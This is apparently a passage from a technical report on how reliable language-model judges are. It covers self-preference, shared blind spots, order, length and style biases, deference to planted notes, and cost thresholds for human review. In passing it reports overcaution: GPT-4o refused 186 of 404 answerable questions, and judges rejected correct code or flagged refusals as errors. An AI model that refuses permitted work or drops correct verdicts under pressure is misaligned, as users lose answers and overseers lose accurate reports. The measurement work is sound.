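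Each model also answered questions from two passages, a true one written by a person and a false one it had written itself. The models relied on the true passage 67% to 81% of the time. But when both passages were false, they relied on their own 63% to 68% of the time on one set of questions and 50% to 58% on the other.

This study tested how models choose among sources, not how they check answers, so its evidence is less reassuring than its title for anyone who runs a judge. Both models also date from 2023.

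Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured same-family bias while comparing three commercial RAG products. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded short factual answers without being told which product had written them, and the majority verdict decided each grade. In trial runs, the OpenAI judge's vote tipped the result in favour of an OpenAI product in 1 of 544 gradings.

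That figure shows how little one judge could sway this panel, but the judge may still have been biased. A biased vote counts only if the other two judges disagree with each other. The judges also had the correct answer, which made their task easier. They were unanimous in 98.9% of the 11,080 gradings in the main comparison.

Usage limits temporarily left 815 gradings without one judge's vote. Twelve of these were tied, and a designated judge settled them. The missing votes later reversed all twelve results, ten of them in favour of the CustomGPT.ai product. The designated judge evidently disagreed with the others on these answers, but that does not establish that it favoured its own model family.

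### Shared blind spots

A judge with no preference for its own outputs can still miss an error if it would make the same mistake as the answering model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%.

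Suppose a judge has no passages or reference answer and passes any answer that matches its own. It then misses an error whenever it would have made the same one:

share of wrong answers passed = chance that the judge is wrong too × chance that both give the same wrong answer

If the judge fails half of the questions that the answering model fails, it passes 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the wrong answers. If the two models chose their wrong options at random, it would pass 17%. A judge that is the same model as the answering model, and always gives the same answer to a given question, would pass every wrong answer.

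Using a different model as the judge therefore helps, but choosing one from another company helps less than one might expect. In this data, after accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. In a second collection of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a basic design added another 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, so upgrading both the judge and the model it checks could make their remaining errors overlap more.

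Models with different brand names may be the same model. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the two models.

The problem also affects specialised judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that general models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, which returns only a verdict and its probability. Using a general model instead would have caught few of those errors.

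### Answering models trained on the judge's outputs

A 2025 study by Li and colleagues, cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that a judge can also favour models trained on text it generated.

A judge's bias towards its own outputs matters most for fine-tuned systems. An organisation without enough approved examples may use a large model to write them, train a smaller model on them and then use the large model as the judge. Any false statement in the training examples can reappear in the smaller model's answers, and the judge is likely to accept it because the judge wrote the original. The connection may not be clear from the models' names, so the organisation needs to record which model wrote its training data.

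### What a panel of judges adds

Panels reduce the influence of any one judge's preferences. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, Pombal and colleagues' five-judge panel cut the ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's failures and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Across all the panels they could form from the twelve models, members' accuracy was much more strongly related to self-preference than the number of model families was.

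Shared blind spots limit what a panel can do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to a grounding check. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If their errors were independent, nine judges would count as nine votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, so the nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

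The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 29 of 319 items (9%). More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped.

Kohli's items probably make the judges look worse than ordinary answers would. The correct label was the majority view of 100 annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which they disagreed. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected. However, the number of effective votes was also about two on a separate test where judges chose the better of two replies, so the overlap is not limited to these items.

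An organisation needs human-labelled answers to find the best single judge. Without them, it may still prefer a panel, which guards against choosing a poor judge. The panel's members should come from different model families. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges with misleading cues, such as a user's stated opinion, and found that a second checker from the same family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to the cues.

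### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each cause calls for a different change, and some popular remedies do little for the most common one.

| Why the judge passes the error | What should help | What is unlikely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A label presents the answer as the judge's own | Removing author names and judging in a new conversation | Asking the judge to be impartial |
| The judge favours text like its own | A judge from another family, or a panel | More reasoning before the verdict |
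| The judge cannot answer the question, or shares the false belief | The source passages, a reference answer or a search | More judges with the same information |
| The answering model learned the error from the judge | A judge that did not write the training data, and references checked by people | A newer version of the same judge |

Researchers on both sides of the dispute have found that more reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that it did not do so in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, and Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others. Yang and colleagues cut their measure of self-preference by 31.5% on average by asking the judge to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, but they did not test whether this helps a judge find more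 wrong answers.

An organisation can find out which cause matters most in its own system by having the judge check its answering model's wrong answers and another model's wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge flags the other model's errors much more often, a judge from another family is worth trying. If it misses both equally often, it probably needs better evidence, and changing the judge alone may achieve little.

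To choose between judges, it is enough to compare their recall and false-flag rates on a random sample of the system's own answers that people have checked. A test built from answers the current judge flagged would leave out the errors it misses because it makes the same mistakes as the answering model.

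## Other biases: length, style, order and prior claims

Features that have no bearing on correctness can also change a judge's verdict, such as the order of two answers, an answer's length or style, or a note about an earlier review. When a judge checks one answer at a time, a bias in the answer's favour causes missed errors, and a bias against it causes false flags.

### Order

A judge that compares two answers may favour one position regardless of content. To measure this, researchers show every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge chooses the first-placed answer half the time, so

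position bias = |share of choices for the first-placed answer − 0.5|

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position bias in 21 judges comparing pairs of chatbot replies. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Stronger models usually showed less bias, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with a score of 0.004, but there were exceptions such as GPT-5.4, which scored 0.083.

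The usual remedy for order bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, which doubles the number of judgments. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%.

This bias matters when an organisation uses a judge to choose between two models or two versions of an answer. It does not arise when a judge checks a single answer against its sources, because there is no second answer to favour.

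### Length

Norman and colleagues also found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge (0 means no relationship).

Another 2026 study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines*, found much larger effects when one answer in a pair contained filler. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and a Llama model preferred the longer answer, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. Claude tended to prefer the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the longer answer was better because the other was cut short, all five chose it at least 88% of the time.

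The second study is better evidence about padding. In ordinary pairs, length varies along with content, so a correlation cannot isolate the effect of length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a measure that at least takes account of which answer is better:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

A judge that checks answers one at a time would miss more long wrong answers if it preferred longer answers. Splitting answers into claims instead leads to more false flags on long answers.

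### Style

A language model grading an exam can give high marks to answers that experts would fail. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Each model drafted a judgment on a test case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the drafts, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

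| Model that wrote the draft | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Use of law (of 30): committee | Use of law (of 30): GPT-4o | Language (of 10): committee | Language (of 10): GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 11B | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-4o passed all three drafts comfortably, although each contained errors that would have disqualified a human candidate. Claude's draft, for example, cited articles that do not exist.

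Karp and colleagues conclude that the automated examiner overvalued style. The marks support this only in part. Almost all of GPT-4o's extra points were for substance, and it gave 85 to Bielik's draft, which the committee found too terse to understand. A judge impressed mainly by good writing should have marked that draft down. GPT-4o missed errors perhaps because it could not tell good legal reasoning from bad, even when given the correct analysis. The evidence is limited, since GPT-4o dates from 2024, there were only three drafts, and the committee knew that machines had written them.

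In a larger study, *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared drafts of literature reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred human drafts in 77% of the decisive comparisons with AI drafts. A Qwen3 model then judged 500 of the comparisons. The table gives Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a ranking.

| Author of the draft | Experts' rating | Judge's rating |
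|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |

On the usual Elo scale, a human draft would beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time according to the experts' ratings, but almost never according to the judge's.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge mistook the fluency typical of models for quality, but they did not test this by changing the style of a draft. Simple self-preference is a poor explanation, because the judge rated GPT-5.2 far above the drafts from its own model. Two judges may also agree because they share the same bias. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with the first on overall usefulness 75% of the time, while the first agreed with the experts only 61% of the time.

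Showing the judge similar comparisons that experts had already decided, along with research suggestions from human drafts, brought its ranking closer to the experts'. The rank correlation rose from 0.467 to 0.792, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation covers only ten ranked entries, but the method also worked better than showing the judge randomly chosen examples. An organisation that asks a judge whether an expert's rewrite improves on a model's answer should first test the judge on cases its own experts have decided.

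### Notes about an earlier verdict

A judge's input may include a colleague's comment, a customer's complaint or the result of a quicker check. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a note could change the verdict of a judge that could inspect the evidence itself by running code, querying databases or searching the web. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, and each dataset came with a program that determined the right verdict.

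The researchers ran each judge three times per task and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with an added sentence saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The table is based on their published counts, which cover about 980 tasks per judge.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% |
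| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.5% | 28% | 42% |

The most accurate judge also yielded most often. All four judges yielded more readily when their original verdict was wrong, so the evidence still had some influence.

A false note of failure leads a judge to flag correct answers, while a false note of success leads it to miss errors. On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. On web research tasks, for example, false notes of failure overturned 53% and false notes of success 14%. The exception was a set of software repairs, where false notes of failure overturned 21% and false notes of success 36%.

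More investigation would not necessarily help, because a judge can reach the right conclusion and then abandon it. In one case, Sonnet confirmed that all 200 customer records had been copied correctly, then marked the task as failed in deference to the expert. A panel of three models classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes as cases like this.

The researchers tested four remedies on Sonnet. The most effective, a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts, cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for every criterion helped little, lowering the share of correct verdicts overturned to 16% and the share of wrong verdicts corrected to 19%.

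Some of the lost corrections were right only by luck. Across the four judges, only about a third of corrections came from a new check that the note prompted, while in 29% of corrections the judge simply adopted a verdict that happened to be right.

The instruction's value depends on how reliable the notes are. If 75 of 100 verdicts are right and notes contradict all 100, the instruction would save about 10 correct verdicts but leave 4 or 5 wrong ones uncorrected. But a competent reviewer's notes would mostly contradict wrong verdicts, and the instruction could then do more harm than good. Brown and colleagues also wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it may work less well elsewhere.

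An organisation can avoid the problem by leaving earlier verdicts out of the judge's input and comparing them with its verdict afterwards. If the input has to mention a concern, asking the judge to check the point is better than stating that the answer is wrong. In a related test, Sonnet had a list of possible errors to look for. When told in notes that the errors were present, it reported 46% to 65% of those it had not already reported, compared with 22% to 24% when asked to check for them.

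### Judges that reject correct work

Some judges find fault with correct answers even without a misleading note. Code review is useful for studying this because tests can show whether a program works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and faulty versions of short programs. One prompt asked only for a verdict, while another also asked for an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen call a rejected correct program a "false negative", which is a false flag in this report's terms.

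The longer prompt produced more false flags and fewer missed errors. With GPT-4o on one benchmark, false flags rose from 26% to 73% of correct programs, while missed errors fell from 2.4% to zero. Nearly half of the mistaken rejections cited a vague logic error, and another 14% were based on an unstated requirement.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the study with six current models and found that many of the "correct" programs were faulty. On one benchmark, the code meant to run the tests never ran them. The table shows how the false-flag rate fell with newer models and better labels.

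| Judges and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, disputed labels also checked against the written requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include Java programs. With the final labels, the judges missed about 1% of faulty programs under either prompt. That figure is probably too low, because Farrag looked hardest at programs that at least one judge had rejected and may have missed faults in the rest.

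Strictness also varies widely between models. On the labels checked with stronger tests, the verdict-only false-flag rate ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Farrag cites another 2026 study in which twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs.

Asking for an explanation therefore produces more false flags, but it also gives the reviewer something to check. Farrag estimates that, for 100 programs of which 10 are faulty, the longer prompt adds about two false flags and provides about nine fixes that pass the tests. People should check the fixes before using them, because when judges rejected programs labelled correct, 17.5% of their edits failed the tests or did not run.

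Showing the judges the results of running a few examples lowered false flags by only 1.5 percentage points, and with the final labels the reduction was indistinguishable from zero.

These programs were short and had written requirements. Answers to customers' questions are often less clear-cut, and a judge can be too strict about them in other ways. For example, the first judge tried for MAM-AI flagged refusals as hallucinations.

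### Changes between runs and scoring formats

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the decision model Jev changed its verdict on about 3% of items over five runs. These items all had an average probability close to 0.5, so the probability shows which verdicts are unstable. Luna, a general model, gave the same verdict twice on only 71 of 82 items.

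Small changes matter most when an organisation compares similar systems. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on measures that included faithfulness. The uncertainty in the average scores was small, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score 97.3% of the time, but its scores for mathematics had a correlation of only 0.026 with human ratings. Norman and colleagues found two judges with reliability above 0.95 that also had a position bias above 0.10. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, points out that averaging several runs reduces random variation but leaves a steady bias in place.

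The scoring format can also change the result. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted in 23.3% of cases, for instance when the answer with the lower score won the comparison.

Part of the reason is that whole-number scores discard information. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving 4 and a 40% chance of deserving 5, and gives another a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of 3. Both receive a 4. Wang and colleagues instead average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

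score = Σ s × P(s)

The first answer then scores 4.4 and the second 3.6. Combining this method with a finer scale cut the conflicts to 14.9%. Using probabilities in a similar way for comparisons cut contradictions within groups of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, from 15.2% to 4.4%. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and the published tests used older judges.

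### Testing a judge by changing one feature

An organisation can measure most of these biases on its own answers. It takes answers that people have labelled wrong or correct and makes a second version of each that differs in one irrelevant feature. To test length, for example, it can add sentences that repeat what the answer already says. A person should confirm that no fact has changed. The judge then checks both versions with the same prompt and sources.

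Evaluators should count changed verdicts separately for wrong and correct answers, and in each direction. The table shows invented results from lengthening 100 wrong and 100 correct answers.

| | Flag became pass | Pass became flag |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 3 |
| Correct answers | 5 | 4 |

Lengthening created 12 missed errors and removed 3, so recall fell by 9 percentage points. The false-flag rate fell by 1 point. If a and b are the two counts in a row and n is the number of answers, the approximate margin of error for the change in rate is

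2 × √(a + b) / n

For the wrong answers, that is about 8 points either way. The loss of recall is probably real, but 100 answers are too few to measure it precisely.

The judge should also check the unchanged answers a second time. If 8 of the 100 verdicts on wrong answers change on a simple repeat, then in a test where 10 change, most of the changes may be random. The direction of the changes also matters. In Farrag's comparison of two prompts, 158 of 2,537 verdicts on programs labelled correct changed from acceptance to rejection and 22 changed the other way, a net increase of 136 rejections, or 5.4 percentage points.

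The same method works for layout, the scoring scale and any notes passed to the judge. Each feature needs its own test, because notes may sway a judge even if length does not. The tests are worth repeating when a provider updates the model, since two models from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were near opposite ends of Norman's ranking for position bias.

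## Which answers are sent to a human

A judge can send an answer to a person either by flagging it as wrong or by abstaining, which means giving no verdict because its confidence is too low. A flag usually points the reviewer to a specific possible error, such as a fee that differs from the one in the guidance. An abstention gives the reviewer less information, and a search or a stronger judge may settle the question without a person.

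A judge that reports a probability of error can use it both to flag answers and to abstain. An answer with a 95% chance of being wrong is a clear flag, and one with a 50% chance is a case for abstention. But whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how serious the error would be. A 10% chance of a wrong drug dose deserves a reviewer's time, while a 50% chance of a misspelt street name may not.

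### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile when the chance of error, multiplied by the harm that the review would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, h the harm prevented and c the cost of the review, the rule is

p × h > c, or p > c / h

If a review costs $3 of staff time and a wrong answer does $60 of harm, reviewers should check every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost, provided that the probabilities are accurate and the reviewer is always right. The cost of a review is fairly easy to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies the review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. The harm is harder to estimate, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of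 the review cost to the harm.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected harm from those mistakes to the cost of a review. Suppose reviewers correct 80% of the wrong answers they see and spoil 1% of the correct ones, and a spoiled answer also does $60 of harm. A review then pays only if

p × 0.80 × $60 − (1 − p) × 0.01 × $60 > $3

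which raises the threshold from 5% to about 7.4%.

Errors that do different amounts of harm need different thresholds for review. If a review costs $3 and a wrong opening time would cost someone $5, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 60%. If a wrong tax deadline would cost $600, a review is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.5%. An organisation can sort questions by topic and set a threshold for each.

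The rule also fails if the probabilities are inaccurate. If a model overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a threshold meant to catch every answer with less than a 95% chance of being right catches only those with less than an 85% chance. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models make this decision themselves. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass it to a person. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for that kind of case.

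The models sent cases to a person at very different levels of accuracy. GPT-5-mini sent half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and case type.

GPT-5-mini made the correct decision 65% of the time, 76% when told that an error is four times as bad as a review, and 87% when also allowed more reasoning. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B was almost always right when the prompt included the accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it didn't. Both models were assessing their own predictions, not another model's answers. Ordinary software should compare a probability with a threshold, but getting a reliable probability is hard.

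### How many flags are false

Many judges return only a flag or a pass, so the organisation has to apply the cost rule to the whole group of flagged answers. The average chance of error in that group is the judge's precision.

The table shows what one judge would do with 1,000 answers at different error rates. It uses the recall of 85.6% and the false-flag rate of just over 20% that Chen and colleagues measured for that judge on questions from *RAGTruth*.

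| Wrong answers | True flags | False flags | Precision | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | 187 | 160 | 54% | 32 |
| 182 (the rate in *RAGTruth*) | 156 | 167 | 48% | 26 |
| 50 | 43 | 194 | 18% | 7 |
| 35 | 30 | 197 | 13% | 5 |

When the answering model improves, the number of true flags falls but the number of false flags rises slightly, because there are more correct answers to flag by mistake. Reviewers find an error in about half of the flags when there are 182 wrong answers, but in only one of every five or six when there are 50.

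Reviewing flagged answers can be worthwhile even when precision is low. With 50 wrong answers, reviewing a flagged answer is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than about 5.5 reviews. Fewer than 1% of the unflagged answers are wrong, so reviewing all of them would be worthwhile only if preventing an error were worth more than about 100 reviews. If the value is between 5.5 and 100 reviews, a service should therefore review the flagged answers and only a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many errors go unflagged.

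The error rates in the first and last rows of the table come from *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges on Korean financial questions. The higher rate comes from a field test of a deployed financial service that uses RAG. Human assessors marked 960 of 2,265 answers as errors, a broad category that included outdated source documents and answers that needed trimming. Experts inspected 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 (51.6%) as hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of the 2,265 answers. This estimate assumes that the 434 were typical of the 960 and that the assessors missed no hallucinations among the other 1,305.

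The lower rate, 3.5%, is the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained false, unsupported or irrelevant claims when it answered 404 questions with passages supplied by the researchers. GPT-4o also refused to answer 186 of the 404 questions although the passages contained the answer. Its error rate was 53% when refusals and attempts to answer unanswerable questions were counted. These figures are approximate because another model, GPT-5-mini, assigned the labels. Even so, an organisation that wants people to review mistaken refusals needs many more reviewers than one looking only for false statements.

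Half of the answers in the main *K-FinHallu* test are wrong, so its precision figures do not carry over to most services. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 88% on the test, meaning that 88% of the answers it flagged were wrong. With the same recall (84%) and false-flag rate (about 11%), its precision would be only 28% in a service where 5% of answers are wrong. Even 28% may be too high, because models planted the errors in the test, and planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

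### When reviewers cannot check everything

When reviewers don't have time for every case worth reviewing, the organisation has to rank the cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* ranks them by expected saving, which is p × h − c when reviewers make no mistakes, and sends the highest-ranked cases to reviewers until time runs out or the expected saving reaches zero. Because the most valuable cases go first, each extra hour of review saves less than the one before.

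Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add the chance that a reviewer can fix the error. A wrong number is easy to correct if the right one is in the cited table. An answer that applies a finding too broadly may need rewriting from scratch. They rank answers by

value = chance of error × ease of correction × severity / cost of review

A test of this method used 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed time to review 144. Ranking by the chance of error alone selected almost only wrong answers, but only about 43 of them had a correction that followed directly from the evidence. Ranking by the full formula raised this to about 102.

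The formula sent none of the answers that overstated their scope to review, and it left more harm, weighted by severity, than ranking answers by the chance of error alone. The test also counted no benefit from withdrawing a wrong answer that nobody could repair, although that prevents harm too. Ease of correction is therefore a better guide for a team that edits answers than for one that can block them. The researchers chose the scores for ease and severity themselves, and no human reviewers took part.

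The threshold should also rise when reviewers are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose time is worth more when other work is waiting. If θ is the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time, K the harm from an error that escapes and κ the speed at which checking reduces the chance of missing it, a review is worth starting only if

p > θ / (κ × K)

If a backlog makes the reviewer's time twice as valuable, the threshold doubles. The best response is to review fewer answers and spend less time on each.

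### How to measure a judge's confidence

Judges often give useless answers when asked how confident they are, although asking is the simplest way to find out. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) compared several measures of confidence on judges that chose the better of two replies. The table shows the results for one judge, Qwen2.5 14B. The scores are AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates correct verdicts from mistaken ones (0.5 is guessing).

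| Confidence measure | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 0.450 | 0.502 | 0.476 |
| Agreement of simulated annotators | 0.600 | 0.627 | 0.608 |
| Probability of the chosen verdict | 0.704 | 0.739 | 0.697 |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 0.777 | 0.809 | 0.744 |

The third measure comes from inside the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word, including the words "A" and "B" that stand for its verdict. For the fourth, the researchers showed the judge each pair of replies in both orders and averaged the two probabilities that it gave to the same reply. They then converted the average, p̄, into an uncertainty score:

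s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

The score s is 0 when the judge is certain and about 0.69 when it is evenly split. If the judge prefers a reply with 90% probability in both orders, s is 0.33. If the probability drops to 30% when the order changes, the average is 60% and s rises to 0.67, so a judge swayed by order counts as unsure.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced simulated annotators to estimate a judge's confidence. The judge is given a few examples of one person's past choices and asked what that person would choose next. The method repeats this with examples from other people and averages the probabilities, so disagreement between the simulated people lowers the confidence. In the paper's tests, this worked better than using the probability the judge assigned to its verdict. For GPT-4 Turbo on one dataset, the average gap between confidence and actual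 accuracy fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. The later comparison found the opposite ranking, but it counted the simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, which discards information.

When a judge checks one answer at a time, the organisation can instead use the judge's probabilities for "true" and "false", if the provider reveals them. If not, the organisation can run the judge several times on the same answer and measure how often the verdict changes.

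### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

None of these scores shows how many mistakes to expect above a given level of confidence. To find out, an organisation needs a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have labelled and the judge has scored. Jung and colleagues use one to set a threshold that limits how often the judge disagrees with people. The user chooses the highest acceptable disagreement rate, α, and the acceptable risk, δ, of exceeding it.

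1. Begin with a very strict threshold, such as a confidence of 0.999, and accept only the verdicts above it.
2. Count the accepted verdicts in the calibration set and the disagreements among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with a probability of at least δ.
4. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. When the bound exceeds α, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

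The third step calculates an exact upper bound on the true disagreement rate from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials. Suppose a threshold accepts 200 verdicts and people disagree with 10 of them. The observed rate is 5%, but a judge with a higher true rate could have produced the same result by chance. With δ at 10%, the upper bound is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes a 10% limit but not a 5% one. It would pass the 5% limit only if people disagreed with at most 5 of the 200 verdicts.

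Small calibration sets make strict limits impossible to prove. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that the upper bound stays above zero even when a test finds no errors. At the same δ, supporting a 5% limit takes 45 accepted verdicts with no disagreements.

Jung and colleagues save money by trying a cheap judge first. If that judge's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. A case goes to a person only if every judge declines it. They calibrate each judge on the cases that the earlier ones declined and divide δ equally among the judges, so the overall guarantee still holds.

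The test used pairs of summaries, with Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo as the judges and 500 labelled pairs for calibration. The target was 90% agreement with people, with δ at 10%. The test ran 1,000 times, each time with a different random split of the data.

| Method | Cases judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo on every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo when at least 90% confident | 89.6% | 42.0% |
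| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold set from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, threshold set from the exact bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

In the last two rows, both methods judged a similar share of cases, but the one without the bound's safety margin missed the target in more than half the runs. With the margin, 44% of the cases would go to people. On another set of comparisons, people agreed with each other 82% of the time on cases the judges declined and 90% of the time on the others, so reviewers can expect to get the harder cases.

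In a test on chatbot replies, the system with cheap judges and five simulated annotators cost 2.8 times as much as one ordinary GPT-4 check of every case. With one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than that check and judged almost as many cases. All these judges are now old and only compared pairs of answers, but the procedure works with any judge and any verdict that people can label.

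### A looser guarantee that accepts more verdicts

*SCOPE* uses a different test for the threshold. Each correct verdict above the threshold subtracts α from a running total, and each mistaken one adds 1 − α. A threshold passes if the total over the calibration set is −1 or lower. With 10 mistakes in 200 accepted verdicts and a 10% limit (α = 0.1), the total is 10 × 0.9 − 190 × 0.1 = −10, which passes. With a 5% limit, the total is 0, which fails.

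This test accepts more verdicts than the exact bound. At a 10% limit, it allows 19 mistakes in 200, whereas the exact bound with δ at 10% allows 14. It is looser because SCOPE keeps the error rate within the limit only on average over many possible calibration sets. An organisation has just one calibration set, so the error rate at its threshold may exceed the limit.

In tests on three sets of paired replies with a 10% error limit, all four judges had average error rates between 9.7% and 9.9%. Averages so close to the limit suggest that many individual runs went over it. The share of cases judged depended heavily on the judge and the data. Qwen2.5 7B could judge only 25% of the cases in MT-Bench, while Qwen2.5 32B could judge 98% of those in RewardBench. The exact bound is the better choice where a missed error would be serious. SCOPE suits large evaluations in which only the average matters.

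### Searching before abstaining

A judge may be uncertain because it lacks a fact that is easy to find. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge first assesses whether a short factual answer is correct without outside sources. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, software searches the web with the original question and gives the judge the top three results. If its uncertainty with these results is above a second threshold, the judge abstains.

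The researchers tested this on 2,000 questions from each of four public collections, with a limit of 20% on mistaken verdicts. The table shows the share of its own answers that Qwen3 8B judged.

| Questions | Own knowledge only | With search | With search, strict correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |

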